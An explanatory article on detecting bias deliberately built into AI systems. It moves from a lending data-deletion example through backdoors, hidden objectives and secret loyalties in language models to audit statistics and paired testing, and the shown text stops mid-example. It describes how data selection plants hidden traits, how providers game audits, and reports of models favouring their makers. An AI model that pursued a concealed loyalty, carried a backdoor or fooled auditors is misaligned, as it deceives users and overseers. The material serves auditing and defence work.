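# Detecting Bias Deliberately Built into AI Systems through Their Training Data

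## What deliberate bias in training data is, and what it takes to catch it

In machine learning, a computer works out a rule from examples instead of a person writing the rule by hand. A bank that wants software to judge loan applications gives a program thousands of past loans, each with facts about the borrower and whether they repaid. The program searches for the rule that reproduces those outcomes with the fewest mistakes. That rule is the model, which the bank then applies to new applicants. The past loans are the training data. Training data curation means choosing, removing, labelling, weighting or writing such examples. Every builder does it, because somebody has to decide what to keep when raw records contain duplicates, typing errors and loans of a kind the bank no longer sells.

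An engineered bias is one that the builder deliberately put into a system, for example to make it work worse for some people. Training data are a convenient place to put such a bias because it doesn't show in the code. In *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas*, Barocas and Selbst (2015) warned the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the US agency that enforces the law against discrimination at work, that an employer could look for innocent-looking facts that reveal race or sex and base hiring decisions on them. Hiding intentional discrimination behind an apparently neutral data-driven process in this way is called masking.

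Barocas and Selbst did not think masking was the main problem. They argued that accidental bias would be far more common, because employment discrimination is already hard to prove and a prejudiced employer would gain little from such complex and costly methods. This is still a sensible starting guess about frequency, but the point about complexity and cost is weaker, since the manipulation in the next example takes one database command.

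### A lender deletes 1,200 loans

A lender has records of 10,000 past loans, 8,000 to people in group A and 2,000 to people in group B. Each group repaid 90% of its loans. Before anyone trains a model, someone deletes 1,200 of the 1,800 loans that group B repaid.

| | Group A | Group B, complete file | Group B, after the deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repaid | 7,200 | 1,800 | 600 |
| Defaulted | 800 | 200 | 200 |
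| Total | 8,000 | 2,000 | 800 |
| Default rate | 10% | 10% | 25% |

Every remaining record is accurate, and an inspector could confirm this by telephoning all 800 group B borrowers left in the file. But group B now looks two and a half times as risky as it is, and checking records one at a time will never reveal that.

The amount of harm depends on the lender's cutoff. Suppose the lender refuses anyone with a predicted risk of default above 15%, and nothing else in the file distinguishes borrowers who repay from those who default. The deletion would then make the lender refuse everyone in group B, when it would otherwise have accepted them all. A lender that refused only people more likely to default than to repay would still accept group B, because 600 repaid loans outnumber 200 defaults. To make that lender refuse group B, the culprit would have to delete more than 1,600 of the 1,800 repaid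 loans.

Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, worked out the general version. They start from the best possible rule for group B and let it be wrong about a fraction $\eta$ of people, since no set of facts predicts repayment perfectly. Each good outcome from group B then stays in the file with probability $\beta$. Among the people whom the rule ought to accept, good outcomes now appear in proportion to $\beta(1-\eta)$ and bad ones in proportion to $\eta$. Once

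$$\beta(1-\eta) < \eta$$

the rule with the fewest errors on the file is to refuse everyone in group B. In their illustration $\eta$ and $\beta$ are both one third, so bad outcomes outnumber good ones by three to two. The lender above also kept a third of the repaid loans, but its $\eta$ is only 10%, so $\beta$ has to fall below one ninth before the inequality holds (hence the 1,600). Deletion is therefore most powerful where outcomes are hard to predict. If $\eta$ were zero, thinning out the good outcomes would do nothing, provided that the file was large enough for some to survive everywhere.

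Someone could also reach 25% by relabelling 300 of group B's repaid loans as defaults, which makes 500 defaults in 2,000. That affects a quarter as many records, but it leaves 300 false labels in the file, and anyone with the payment histories can find them. Another way is to have the training program count each of the 200 defaults three times, giving 600 in 2,400, which leaves no record missing or false. Blum and Stangl treat mislabelling and missing records as separate kinds of bias, and the difference matters a good deal to a builder who fears an inspection.

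The usual quality check does not catch the doctoring. Developers set aside part of the file, train the model on the rest and measure how well it predicts the part it has not seen. But the loans they set aside come from the same doctored file, so a quarter of group B's loans in the test are defaults too, and the model looks accurate. Barocas's *How Machines Learn to Discriminate* explains that standard evaluation generally misses tainted examples because it treats the training data as the ground truth.

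### Proxies, and what the law asks

A lender's model can still be biased against a group without a column for group membership, because it can use a proxy, which is a permitted input, such as a postcode, that stands in for a protected trait. Suppose 1,500 of group B's loans and 500 of group A's went to a single district, and all 1,200 deletions come from there. The district's default rate in the file rises from 10% to 25%, while every other district stays at 10%. A model that uses postcodes but has no data on group membership will now reject applicants from that district, who make up three quarters of group B and about 6% of group A.

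Proxies can also appear in a model without anyone planting them. In their testimony, Barocas and Selbst described Evolv, a company that predicted which employees would soon quit and found that the distance between home and workplace was one of the best predictors. Evolv stopped using it because it also correlates with race where neighbourhoods are racially segregated, but other companies kept using it. They add that there is no obvious point at which a correlation with race becomes too strong, or at which an input is relevant enough to excuse one. That uncertainty helps a builder who is masking deliberate bias, because the proxy may also be a real predictor of the outcome.

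US law has two doctrines for such cases. Both concern protected groups, meaning people who share a trait, such as race or sex, on which the law forbids discrimination. Disparate treatment is treating people differently because of the trait, and it generally requires proof of intent. Disparate impact is a neutral-looking practice that harms one protected group more than others, regardless of intent. The refused borrowers can claim disparate treatment if somebody can show why the lender deleted the loans. Otherwise they need disparate impact, which Barocas and Selbst (2014), in *Big Data's Disparate Impact*, call the best doctrinal hope in employment cases where no one can demonstrate intent.

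In lending, that fallback has shrunk. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau published a rule on April 22, 2026, in force since July 21, under which the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not authorise disparate-impact claims (Husch Blackwell, *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*, 2026). On the Bureau's reading, a borrower who sues under that Act has to prove intent. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community development corporations challenged the rule in federal court on October 29, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), a press release from one of the groups representing them.

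### The same file without a culprit

The arithmetic is the same whether or not someone removed the 1,200 loans deliberately. They could have been lost when the lender moved to a new computer system and the transfer dropped closed accounts from a few branches. Blum and Stangl had unintended bias in mind, where good outcomes from a disadvantaged group may be scarce in the data for cultural reasons or because those people had other options.

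Barocas, in *Data Mining and the Discourse on Discrimination*, describes a case raised by the researcher Kate Crawford, in which Boston used an app called Street Bump to detect potholes through the motion sensors in drivers' phones. Fewer people in poorer districts owned smartphones, so a city that relied on the reports would have repaired fewer streets there. Past prejudice can also enter training data unintentionally. If an employer used to reject graduates of women's colleges, a program trained on its past decisions may go on rejecting them, and the program's builders may not know. Barocas argues that in cases of deliberate masking, data mining is a tool for someone who already discriminates, and is not itself discriminatory. That description is fair, but it separates deliberate from accidental bias only by intent, which an auditor who has only the data file cannot observe.

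### Hidden objectives in language models

Language models, the systems behind chatbots, learn from text, and builders then train them further on smaller sets of example conversations. People select both the text and the conversations, and can use that selection to bias a model deliberately. A builder might want a model to speak a little more warmly of one politician or steer customers towards one company, without aiming to harm any group. A hidden objective is an aim that a model pursues but does not disclose when asked. It may operate all the time or only in response to a trigger, a condition in the input such as the name of a particular candidate.

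There is a close counterpart to the deleted loans. *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, a 2026 paper by Aden-Ali and colleagues, introduces a way of planting a trait in a model purely by choosing which rows of an ordinary dataset to keep. Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, adapted the method to plain pairs of prompts and answers, where it is easy to follow. Take an existing model and write an instruction $s$ that gives it the desired trait. For every prompt $x$ and answer $y$ in the dataset, compute

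$$\log p(y \mid s, x) - \log p(y \mid x)$$

which measures how much more probable the answer becomes once the instruction is present. Keep the rows with the highest scores, throw the instruction away and train a new model on what is left. Each row nudges the new model only slightly, but the nudges all point the same way. Aden-Ali and colleagues used selection of this kind on real datasets to give models particular preferences, a different persona, and even a habit of replying in a language that did not occur in the data. The same selected rows worked on models of different designs. As with the loans, the builder wrote nothing false and in fact wrote nothing at all.

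Training data can also change a model's behaviour by accident. Ye and colleagues cite a dataset for teaching business skills that unintentionally made Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.7 less honest. So strange behaviour in a language model is poor evidence of deliberate bias.

Researchers have begun to use the term "secret loyalty", which *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* defines as a model advancing the interests of a specific actor, such as a hostile state or an executive at an AI company, without operators, auditors or users knowing. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, a post by Forethought on the forum LessWrong, summarises that paper but adds the condition that someone caused the loyalty intentionally. This condition matters for real cases. In July 2025 users found that Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, looked up Musk's stated views before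 answering some political questions. According to the Forethought post, xAI called this unintended. Whether the behaviour was a secret loyalty in Forethought's sense depends on what people at xAI intended, which questioning Grok could not settle.

### The builder as an opponent

Much fairness testing assumes that the builder wants to find problems. A builder who engineered the bias wants to hide it from the auditor, and is well placed to do so after choosing the data, training the model and often supplying the answers that the auditor sees. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) notes that regulatory audits are usually announced or easy to spot. A provider can then guess which test cases belong to which groups and equalize approval rates across them during the audit.

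The builder can also choose which evidence to show. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) observes that a company under outside pressure only has to appear fair, and cites earlier work in which biased sampling fooled auditors when the company published a dataset as proof of its fairness. The lender could easily do this. Suppose its model approves 800 of 1,000 applicants from group A and 300 of 1,000 from group B. If the lender publishes 200 approvals and 50 refusals from each group, the sample contains only real decisions but shows 80% approval for both groups.

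Bias built into software is easier to test for in one respect than bias in a person's decisions. An auditor can query a stored model as often as needed, changing one fact each time, but can't have a loan officer remake a decision from last March under the same conditions with one fact changed. In *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms*, Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues argue on similar grounds that algorithms could make discrimination easier to detect than it is in human decisions, provided the appropriate requirements are in place. If a lender keeps neither the old model nor the old loan file, nobody can rerun the decision.

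### Four findings that need separate proof

The sentence "The lender's AI is biased on purpose" contains four claims, and evidence for one may do little to support the others.

Unequal outcomes are the easiest to establish. If the lender approves 85% of group A's applicants and 40% of group B's, you can find the gap by counting decisions, and disparate impact statistics are formal versions of that count. You can't establish the cause by counting. Group B's applicants may have asked for larger loans that year, or loan officers may have overruled the software.

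To show that the model causes the gap, an auditor has to hold everything else constant. The standard method is the paired test, also called an audit study or correspondence audit, in which the auditor submits two cases that differ only in a signal of group membership, such as a name, and compares the decisions.

Showing that the training data caused the discrimination takes further evidence, because a model can discriminate for reasons unrelated to missing records. The builder might have subtracted points from applicants in certain postcodes after training, or set the model to predict late payments when the lender's real concern was default. The clearest test would be to restore the 1,200 missing loans, retrain the model with the same code and see whether the gap closes, but few auditors can do this.

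Proving intent can require evidence about the people involved, because a faulty transfer and a deliberate deletion can leave identical files, models and refusals. Intent also doesn't imply the other findings. For example, an employee might delete the loan records out of malice, but no applicant would be harmed if the lender then shelved the model.

In *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) asked 21 language models from seven AI companies to discuss 206 negative news stories about those companies, using 25 different prompts. Other models scored how favourable each answer was. On the study's scale, 0 means no favouritism, and 1 means total favour for the model's own maker and total disfavour for the rest. xAI's models scored 0.15, DeepSeek's 0.08, Anthropic's 0.05 and OpenAI's 0.04, all very unlikely to be due to chance. Models from Google, Meta and Alibaba showed no such effect.

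That is strong evidence of unequal treatment, and the systems themselves produced it, since no human edited their answers. Finke and Casper say plainly that their experiments do not show why it happens. A company may have wanted it. Anthropic's published principles do tell its model to be cautious about its own actions that could damage the company's reputation. The training data may instead have included cheerful internal writing by employees, without any intent to bias the model. Or a model that can identify its maker may have developed a tendency to protect that company without being trained to. The cause may also lie outside the training data, because a company can steer a finished model through standing instructions.

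### What the auditor gets to see

Which of the four findings an audit can establish depends largely on access. Black-box access, which lets auditors only put inputs to a model and see its outputs, is enough for paired tests. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that every audit should have at least this much, since it yields concrete evidence about the actual system. But black-box access has serious limits. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) point out that auditors can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, so they may never see a behaviour that depends on an unusual trigger, and that a developer who knows the tests can adjust the model's answers to them. A clean result also means little if the test could not have found anything. One safeguard is a planted control, a known bias that the auditors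 insert to check that their method detects it.

White-box access lets auditors inspect a model's internal parameters and computations. They can then search for inputs that provoke bad behaviour instead of guessing at them, or retrain a copy of the model to bring out dormant abilities. Researchers measure how much this access helps by running auditing games, in which one team trains a hidden behaviour into a model and others try to find it. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* notes that white-box access typically doesn't include the training data, so an auditor could inspect every parameter of the lender's model without learning that the 1,200 loans existed.

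Casper and colleagues class the data as "outside-the-box" access, along with source code, documentation and the builder's own test results. But *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* counts source code as white-box, so an auditor negotiating for "white-box access" would do well to list the items it covers. For engineered bias, it also helps to distinguish between kinds of outside-the-box access. The training data can show what the model learned from, but the edited file alone looks like any other file with 800 group B loans. To detect the edit, an auditor needs either data provenance, which is the record of where the data came from and what anyone did to them, or a copy of the original 10,000 loans for comparison.

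Internal records, such as deletion logs, emails and meeting minutes, are the most likely place to find out who removed the loans and what they hoped to achieve. The builder writes and stores these records and decides how long to keep them.

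## What mathematics says can and cannot be detected

Cryptographers have proved that a builder can hide some behaviours in a model so well that no practical test will find them. The proof concerns backdoors, which are hidden mechanisms that let whoever holds a secret key change a model's output by slightly altering the input. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays an outside company to train its loan model. The company could keep a key and illicitly sell applicants advice on which small details of an application to change so that the model approves it. The bank would check the model's accuracy on loans it had set aside, find nothing wrong and start using it.

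### What the theorem covers

With black-box access, the result applies to any model at all. Write $h$ for the clean model and $\tilde h$ for the one with the backdoor. Let $A$ be any efficient test that submits inputs, reads the outputs and ends with a verdict of 1 for "backdoored" or 0 for "clean". Then

$$\left|\Pr[A^{\tilde h}=1]-\Pr[A^{h}=1]\right| \le \text{a negligible amount}$$

so the test accuses the clean model almost exactly as often as the guilty one. "Efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than some polynomial in the length of the key, and "negligible" means smaller than one over any such polynomial. Goldwasser and colleagues in fact prove something stronger, which is that nobody without the key can feasibly find even one input on which the two models differ.

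These results assume that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Nobody has proved that they do, but digital signatures and most other cryptography depend on them, so an auditor would be unwise to assume that they don't exist.

The 2022 paper's guarantee for white-box access is stronger, but it is proved only for two simple kinds of model, random Fourier features and neural networks with a single hidden layer. In both, the first layer is random and training adjusts only what comes after it. An auditor who has every parameter of such a model, the training data and even the random numbers used in training still can't tell whether it has a backdoor. The proof for random Fourier features assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids in many dimensions) are hard, as does much of the encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. The proof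 for neural networks assumes that it is hard to find a tightly connected cluster hidden in a random network. Neither proof applies to modern language models, which have many layers, all of them changed by training. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) extends white-box undetectability to a constrained class of deep networks. It also points out that outsiders can outdo the key holder in the lattice-based version from 2022.

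The black-box result means that clean queries, however many an auditor runs, cannot certify that a model has no backdoor. Access to the parameters may help, since Goldwasser and colleagues concede that someone who can read the model might notice their general-purpose backdoor. In the white-box cases, the training data would not help an auditor, because the builder runs the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and interferes only with the random numbers. A reviewer could check every record and find them all genuine. A client could supply the random numbers and demand proof that the trainer used them. That works when the trainer only rents out computing power, but it is much harder when the client is also paying for the trainer's judgement about how to build the model.

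### Triggers that come from the data

A builder who works only through training data has less freedom than the one in the theorem. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) considers triggers that reach the model only through the labels on its training examples. If 500 labelled examples are enough to teach a model to recognise the trigger, anyone else with 500 such examples can run the same training and get their own recogniser. If the trigger follows a rule too hard to learn from examples, the builder's training fails as well. Kaneko tested this on four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, using triggers that depended on a secret. The attacker's success and the defender's reconstruction rose together when the secret was easy, and both stayed at chance when it was cryptographically hard.

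This mainly helps someone who already has a suspicion. The defender needs examples marked as triggering or not triggering, which an auditor with no idea what the trigger is won't have. Such examples usually come from deliberate attempts to provoke the model or from the analysis of an incident. Kaneko's result is also about reconstructing a trigger, not detecting that one exists. The proof doesn't seem to cover behaviour planted by selecting whole rows, because the choice of inputs then carries information too. For some datasets of that kind, a separate proof shows that the rows identify the hidden instruction.

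Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* that, without assumptions about what honest data look like, a planted trigger is just another feature of the data. They pasted hats onto some of the cat pictures in a training set and left the labels unchanged. Adding a hat to a picture of something else then pushed the model towards answering "cat". They also found that a tennis ball already worked as a trigger in a standard image collection that nobody had tampered with. Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024) proved in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* that no detector works against every possible adversary, except when the data can take very few values, although detectors can still succeed in specific settings. In practice a reviewer has to decide what kind of tampering to look for, and will miss other kinds.

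### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, describe a method that cleans a model's answers without checking whether the model has a backdoor. They compare it to washing your hands, which removes germs whether or not you can see any. In their example, a tax authority buys a fraud-screening model from a company that has secretly built in a blacklist of people to flag and a whitelist of people to pass.

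Suppose the true risk of fraud is close to a linear function of the facts on the tax return. The authority can then score a person's return without relying on the model's answer for it. It draws two random points that lie on a straight line with that return, chosen so that each on its own looks like a random return. It asks the model to score those two points and extends the line through the scores to estimate the score for the person's return. It repeats this several times with new points and takes the median. The blacklist has no effect, because the method hardly ever asks the model about anyone on it.

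The method needs a model that is accurate on most inputs, which the authority can check easily with a random sample of correctly labelled cases. It also depends on the true relationship between inputs and correct outputs. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that the method works when this relationship is close to a linear function, a polynomial or a member of a class that includes shallow decision trees, each under assumptions about how the inputs are distributed. It is an open question whether loan repayment resembles any of these cases, and in the basic linear version errors can grow in proportion to the number of input variables. The proofs show that the idea can work, but the method is still some way from being ready for regulators to use.

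Another approach is to examine each input as it arrives. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, treat this as a game. The attacker picks a function, receives a randomly chosen trigger and alters the function so that its output changes at the trigger but on no more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of all inputs. The defender then receives either the original function with a random input or the altered function with its trigger, and must decide which. A good strategy is to use the model's answers on other inputs to learn what it should answer on this one, then compare that with its actual answer.

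With unlimited computing power, the defender's best chance of winning is about $1 - \mathrm{VC}\cdot\varepsilon$, up to a constant factor on the second term, and never below one half. VC is the VC dimension, which measures how flexible the class of functions is by the size of the largest set of points that its functions can label in every possible way. With realistic computing power, defence is possible whenever the class is efficiently learnable. Under cryptographic assumptions, it is impossible for the very broad class of all reasonably sized circuits.

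### Ordinary applicants hold no key

None of this hides the bias of a lender whose model refuses group B. That model turns down honest applications that nobody has altered, and the 2022 definition of undetectability excludes it. If no efficient test can distinguish $\tilde h$ from $h$, the two must approve almost exactly the same share of randomly drawn applicants, so inputs that trigger the backdoor must be vanishingly rare among ordinary ones. In the lending example, group B makes up a fifth of the file. Cryptography cannot hide a model that refuses all its members when the clean model would accept them, because the two models are easy to tell apart.

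This result depends partly on comparison with a clean model, which a real auditor rarely has. The auditor needs some other standard for what the model should have decided, such as its decision on a matching applicant or whether similar borrowers repaid.

A backdoor could still be used to discriminate if the key holder shared the key along group lines. For example, brokers who deal only with group A might learn how to adjust their clients' forms. An auditor's test applications wouldn't reveal this, because the auditor doesn't know the adjustment. If enough clients used the adjustment, the lender's real approvals would show a gap between the groups, but an auditor couldn't tell the cause from the approval counts. The tax authority's blacklist is a different kind of exception. The people on it submit ordinary returns, but there may be so few of them that an auditor never tests one.

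### How many queries it takes

Let $p$ be the share of ordinary queries on which a behaviour appears. One random query misses it with probability $1-p$, and $n$ independent queries all miss it with probability $(1-p)^n$. To see it at least once with 95% probability, the auditor needs $(1-p)^n \le 0.05$, or

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

because $\ln 0.05$ is almost exactly $-3$ and $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$ when $p$ is small.

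| Share of ordinary queries affected | Queries for a 95% chance of seeing it |
|---|---|
| 1 in 5 | 14 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 2,995,731 |

Suppose a lender decides 100,000 applications a year and a hidden bias changes the outcome for $N$ of them. Then $p = N/100{,}000$, and the auditor needs about $300{,}000/N$ queries. If the bias harms 10,000 people, 30 queries will probably find it, but if it harms ten people, the auditor needs 30,000. Biases that harm more people are easier to find by random sampling, so a builder can evade it by targeting a few people but not while excluding a whole group.

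Conversely, if $n$ queries reveal nothing amiss, the auditor can be 95% confident only that the behaviour affects less than about $3/n$ of cases. An audit of 500 clean queries is therefore compatible with a bias that affects 600 of this lender's applicants every year.

If a model is biased against applicants from one district, test applications from other districts will not reveal it, and the calculation fails altogether if the model behaves differently during audits. The auditor also has to recognise the behaviour. That is easy when a chatbot keeps recommending one company for no reason, but a wrongful refusal looks like any other refusal, so each "query" has to become a paired test. If the bias lowers group B's chances only slightly, the auditor cannot prove it from one odd decision and has to compare rates. The sample needed grows with the inverse square of the gap, so detecting a gap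 half as large takes four times as many applications.

Choosing queries well can reduce the number an auditor needs, but only to a point. *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (2026) gives a lower bound on the number of queries that holds even when the auditor chooses each query based on earlier answers and the model's owner is honest.

### When deleted loans show up in the predictions

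Sampling can reveal a bias without showing that it came from the training data. *Provable Detection of Propagating Sampling Bias in Prediction Models* (Ravishankar, Mo and colleagues, AAAI 2023) proves when one kind of doctored data becomes detectable in a model's predictions.

They start with a training file in which someone has multiplied the odds of a certain outcome by a factor $\Delta$ for one subgroup. If the true probability is $p$ (here a borrower's chance of default), a model trained on plenty of such data will predict

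$$\frac{\Delta p}{\Delta p + 1 - p}$$

An auditor then takes a separate, undoctored set of cases with known outcomes and runs a program called Bias Scan. For each subgroup, the program calculates how much better the outcomes would fit if the model's predicted odds for that subgroup were lower. It reports the subgroup with the highest score. Since luck alone will produce some score, Ravishankar and colleagues derive a threshold that an innocent model exceeds with probability at most $\alpha$:

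$$h(\alpha) \approx 0.202\,M + 0.523\,\Phi^{-1}(1-\alpha)\sqrt{M}$$

Here $M$ is the number of distinct combinations of facts in the test data, and $\Phi^{-1}(1-\alpha)$ is 1.645 when $\alpha$ is 5%. The threshold doesn't depend on the number of test cases, but a biased subgroup's score keeps growing as cases accumulate. So the probability of detecting any $\Delta$ even slightly above 1 approaches 100% as the training and test data grow.

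In the lending example, group B's true odds of default are 200 to 1,800, or 1 to 9. Deleting 1,200 repaid loans makes them 200 to 600, or 1 to 3, so $\Delta$ is 3. Each group B loan in the test set adds on average

$$\ln(\Delta p + 1 - p) - p\ln\Delta = \ln 1.2 - 0.1 \ln 3 \approx 0.072$$

to the score. Suppose the file has 40 combinations of facts, say two groups, four districts and five income bands. The threshold at 5% is then about 13.5, and the average score reaches it at roughly 190 group B loans. Chance variation in who defaults moves the score by several points, so an auditor who wanted a 95% probability of success would need more like 320.

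A careful culprit would delete less. Removing 667 repaid loans is enough to push group B just over the lender's 15% cutoff.

| Repaid group B loans deleted | Default rate in the file | $\Delta$ | Lender's treatment of group B | Test loans at which the average score reaches the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 14.3% | 1.50 | Accepts all | about 1,640 |
| 667 | just over 15% | 1.59 | Refuses all | about 1,240 |
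| 1,200 | 25% | 3.00 | Refuses all | about 190 |

The smaller deletion does the same harm as the larger one but takes more than six times as much evidence to detect. An auditor would need an untampered sample of outcomes for 1,240 group B borrowers, and the lender has only lent to 2,000 of them. These figures are rough because the theorem assumes an unlimited training file, while the doctored file contains at most 1,400 group B loans.

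The proofs also assume that the doctored file still covers every combination of facts that occurs in reality, that no combination makes the outcome certain, and that there are more than about 30 combinations. The assumption most likely to fail is that the model can learn whatever pattern the data contain. Ravishankar and colleagues tested this on records of 7,214 defendants in Broward County, Florida. The news organisation ProPublica had compiled the records to investigate COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts reoffending. The researchers inflated the apparent risk of either all women or white women only, then trained their own models on the altered records.

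In most versions, the scan flagged nearly the right group once $\Delta$ passed the predicted threshold. The exception was a logistic regression trained on the data biased against white women. This simple model adds up separate effects for each fact, so it could not represent an effect specific to white women and instead learned weaker biases against all women and all white people. The overlap between the flagged group and the true target levelled off at about 0.4, where 1 would be a perfect match. Adding a term for white women to the model solved the problem. A planted bias can therefore affect people the builder did not intend to target, and an auditor who relies on the model's predictions may name the wrong target.

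The same researchers also applied the scan to 760,489 street stops by New York police, and it again flagged a large subgroup, although the imbalance came from policing and had not been planted for the test. A high score means that the predictions overstate risk for some group. If the model can learn any pattern in its data, the likely cause is an unrepresentative training file, but the score is the same whether someone deleted the loans or a computer lost them.

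Finding undoctored outcomes may be the hardest part. Test loans from the doctored file share its bias, so the score would stay near zero. Once the model is in use, recent loans won't help either, because a lender that refuses everyone in group B never learns which of them would have repaid. The auditor needs outcomes from before the refusals began, or from another lender that served similar people.

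## Paired testing: changing one detail and comparing the decisions

Unlike Bias Scan, a paired test doesn't need repayment records, because the auditor only compares the decisions on two matched applications. The applicants can therefore be fictitious.

### From car showrooms to résumés

The US Department of Housing and Urban Development pioneered the method in the 1970s to study how minority home buyers and renters fared, according to a textbook chapter, *Testing discrimination in practice*. Early audits used real people. The chapter describes one in which Ian Ayres and Peter Siegelman sent 38 testers to bargain at about 150 car dealerships. Paired testers differed in race or sex and bargained for the same model at the same dealership, usually a few days apart. All the testers were 28 to 32 years old, wore similar clothes, arrived in similar rented cars and followed a script. Dealers' final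 offers to Black men were about $1,100 higher than their final offers to white men.

Even when researchers match two people carefully, a dealer may react to a difference they overlooked. Written applications reduce this risk. For *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?*, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) answered newspaper job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with fictitious résumés. They gave each résumé a white-sounding or Black-sounding name at random, so a strong résumé was as likely to carry one kind of name as the other. Résumés with white-sounding names got 50% more callbacks.

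Kline, Rose and Walters (2022), in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, applied the same idea to 108 very large companies. For each company they looked for up to 125 entry-level vacancies, all in different counties. They normally sent each vacancy four pairs of applications, with one distinctively Black name and one distinctively white name in each pair. A first name counted as distinctive if more than 90% of the people who have it are of one race. They sent the pairs a day or two apart to make employers less likely to notice, then waited 30 days for a call, an email or a text message. Over about 83,000 applications, employers contacted 25.1% of the white-named applicants and 23.0% of the Black-named ones.

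In their study, men and women heard back equally often overall, but some companies favoured men and others favoured women. The gap between men's and women's response rates had a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points across companies. Similarly, an auditor who pooled results from several lenders could miss biases that cancel out.

### Heckman's objection

Heckman argued in *Detecting Discrimination* (1998) that audits can find discrimination where none exists and hide it where it does. Auditors match applicants on the qualities they can control, but employers also act on other qualities. The method works only if those other qualities are distributed the same way in both groups, and Heckman pointed out that nobody had verified this.

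A paired test can mislead if traits the auditor can't control vary more in one group than in the other, even when their averages are equal. Suppose a firm calls everyone who scores above 10, whatever their group, and the auditor's résumés are worth 8 points. The firm also adds or subtracts points for things outside the auditor's control. These adjustments average zero in both groups, but their standard deviation is 1 point in group A and 2 points in group B. About 16% of group B will then get a call and only 2% of group A, so the firm appears to favour group B. If the auditor repeats the test with résumés worth 12 points, 98% of group A and 84% of group B will get a call, and the same firm appears to favour group A. One safeguard is to send applications of varying quality and see how the gap changes.

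Written applications don't fully remove the problem, because an employer can still guess at what the page leaves out, and may be less sure of the guess for one group than for another. The objection is much weaker as an argument about causes when software makes the decision, because the model receives only the text. If two texts differ only in the name and the answers reliably differ, the name caused the difference. The model may be using the name to guess at other qualities, but that would be no defence for its owner. Kline and colleagues expect courts to treat a claim that one group is less productive as a pretext.

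Changing the name on a loan application can alter a yes-or-no decision only if the applicant is close to the approval cutoff. Biased lending software may therefore look fair if the auditor submits only applications from excellent borrowers.

Heckman also objected that audits survey the average firm, whereas discrimination in the market as a whole depends on the marginal one. This objection matters much less to an auditor who suspects one particular lender than to an economist measuring a labour market. But the auditor has to prove a case against a single decision-maker, and most audit studies were not designed for that.

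### How many applications it takes to accuse one employer

Kline and Walters (2020), in *Reasonable Doubt*, worked out when a paired test can show discrimination in a particular job. They assume that each job has a callback probability for white names and one for Black names, and define discrimination as a difference between the two. A few applications give only a rough estimate of either probability.

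Suppose an employer receives two applications of each kind, and calls both white applicants and neither Black one. A fair employer who calls half of all applicants will do this by chance one time in 16. An employer who calls half of the white applicants and none of the Black ones will do it one time in four. The pattern is therefore four times as likely to come from the discriminator. But if only 17% of employers discriminate, the probability that this one does is

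$$\frac{0.17 \times 0.25}{0.17 \times 0.25 + 0.83 \times 0.0625} \approx 0.45$$

so the auditor would be wrong more often than right.

Kline and Walters improve on this by using the whole experiment to estimate how common discrimination is and how callback rates vary, then applying those estimates to each job. In data from one earlier experiment, they calculate that at least 85% of the jobs with this pattern discriminate. That is far above 45%, largely because employers tend to call back nearly everyone or nearly no one, and a fair employer of either kind would seldom call back exactly two of four applicants. The 85% is less certain than it sounds, though, because a simpler model they fitted to the same data gives 62%, which is below the supposed minimum.

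They then simulated a regulator who investigates a job only when the probability of discrimination exceeds 80%. With four applications per job, the regulator would catch almost no discriminating employers. With ten, the regulator would catch about 7.5% of the jobs where employers discriminate and wrongly investigate fewer than 0.2% of the others. If employers discriminate in 170 of 1,000 jobs, the regulator would correctly investigate about 13, wrongly investigate fewer than two, and miss about 157.

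Sending hundreds of applications to one vacancy would overwhelm the employer, but a company with many vacancies can receive more in total. Kline and colleagues aimed for 1,000 applications per company, which was enough to identify 23 of the 108 companies as discriminating against Black applicants, though about one of the 23 is likely to be a mistake. A tester can send a language model any number of applications for the same vacancy.

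### The arithmetic of a paired test

In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) tested 14 language models in this way. They took about 6,000 real advertisements for entry-level jobs in the United States and wrote four pairs of candidates for each, for a total of 24,024 pairs per model. The two candidates in a pair had the same education, work history, age and sex, but one had a distinctively white name and the other a distinctively Black name. They submitted each candidate separately and told the model to act as a hiring manager and answer "yes" or "no" to whether the candidate should get a phone interview.

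GPT-3.5-turbo, which OpenAI released in 2023, produced these results:

| Decision | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Same answer for both candidates | 22,628 |
| Yes to the white-named candidate only | 953 |
| Yes to the Black-named candidate only | 443 |

The gap in callback rates is

$$\frac{953 - 443}{24{,}024} = 2.12 \text{ percentage points}$$

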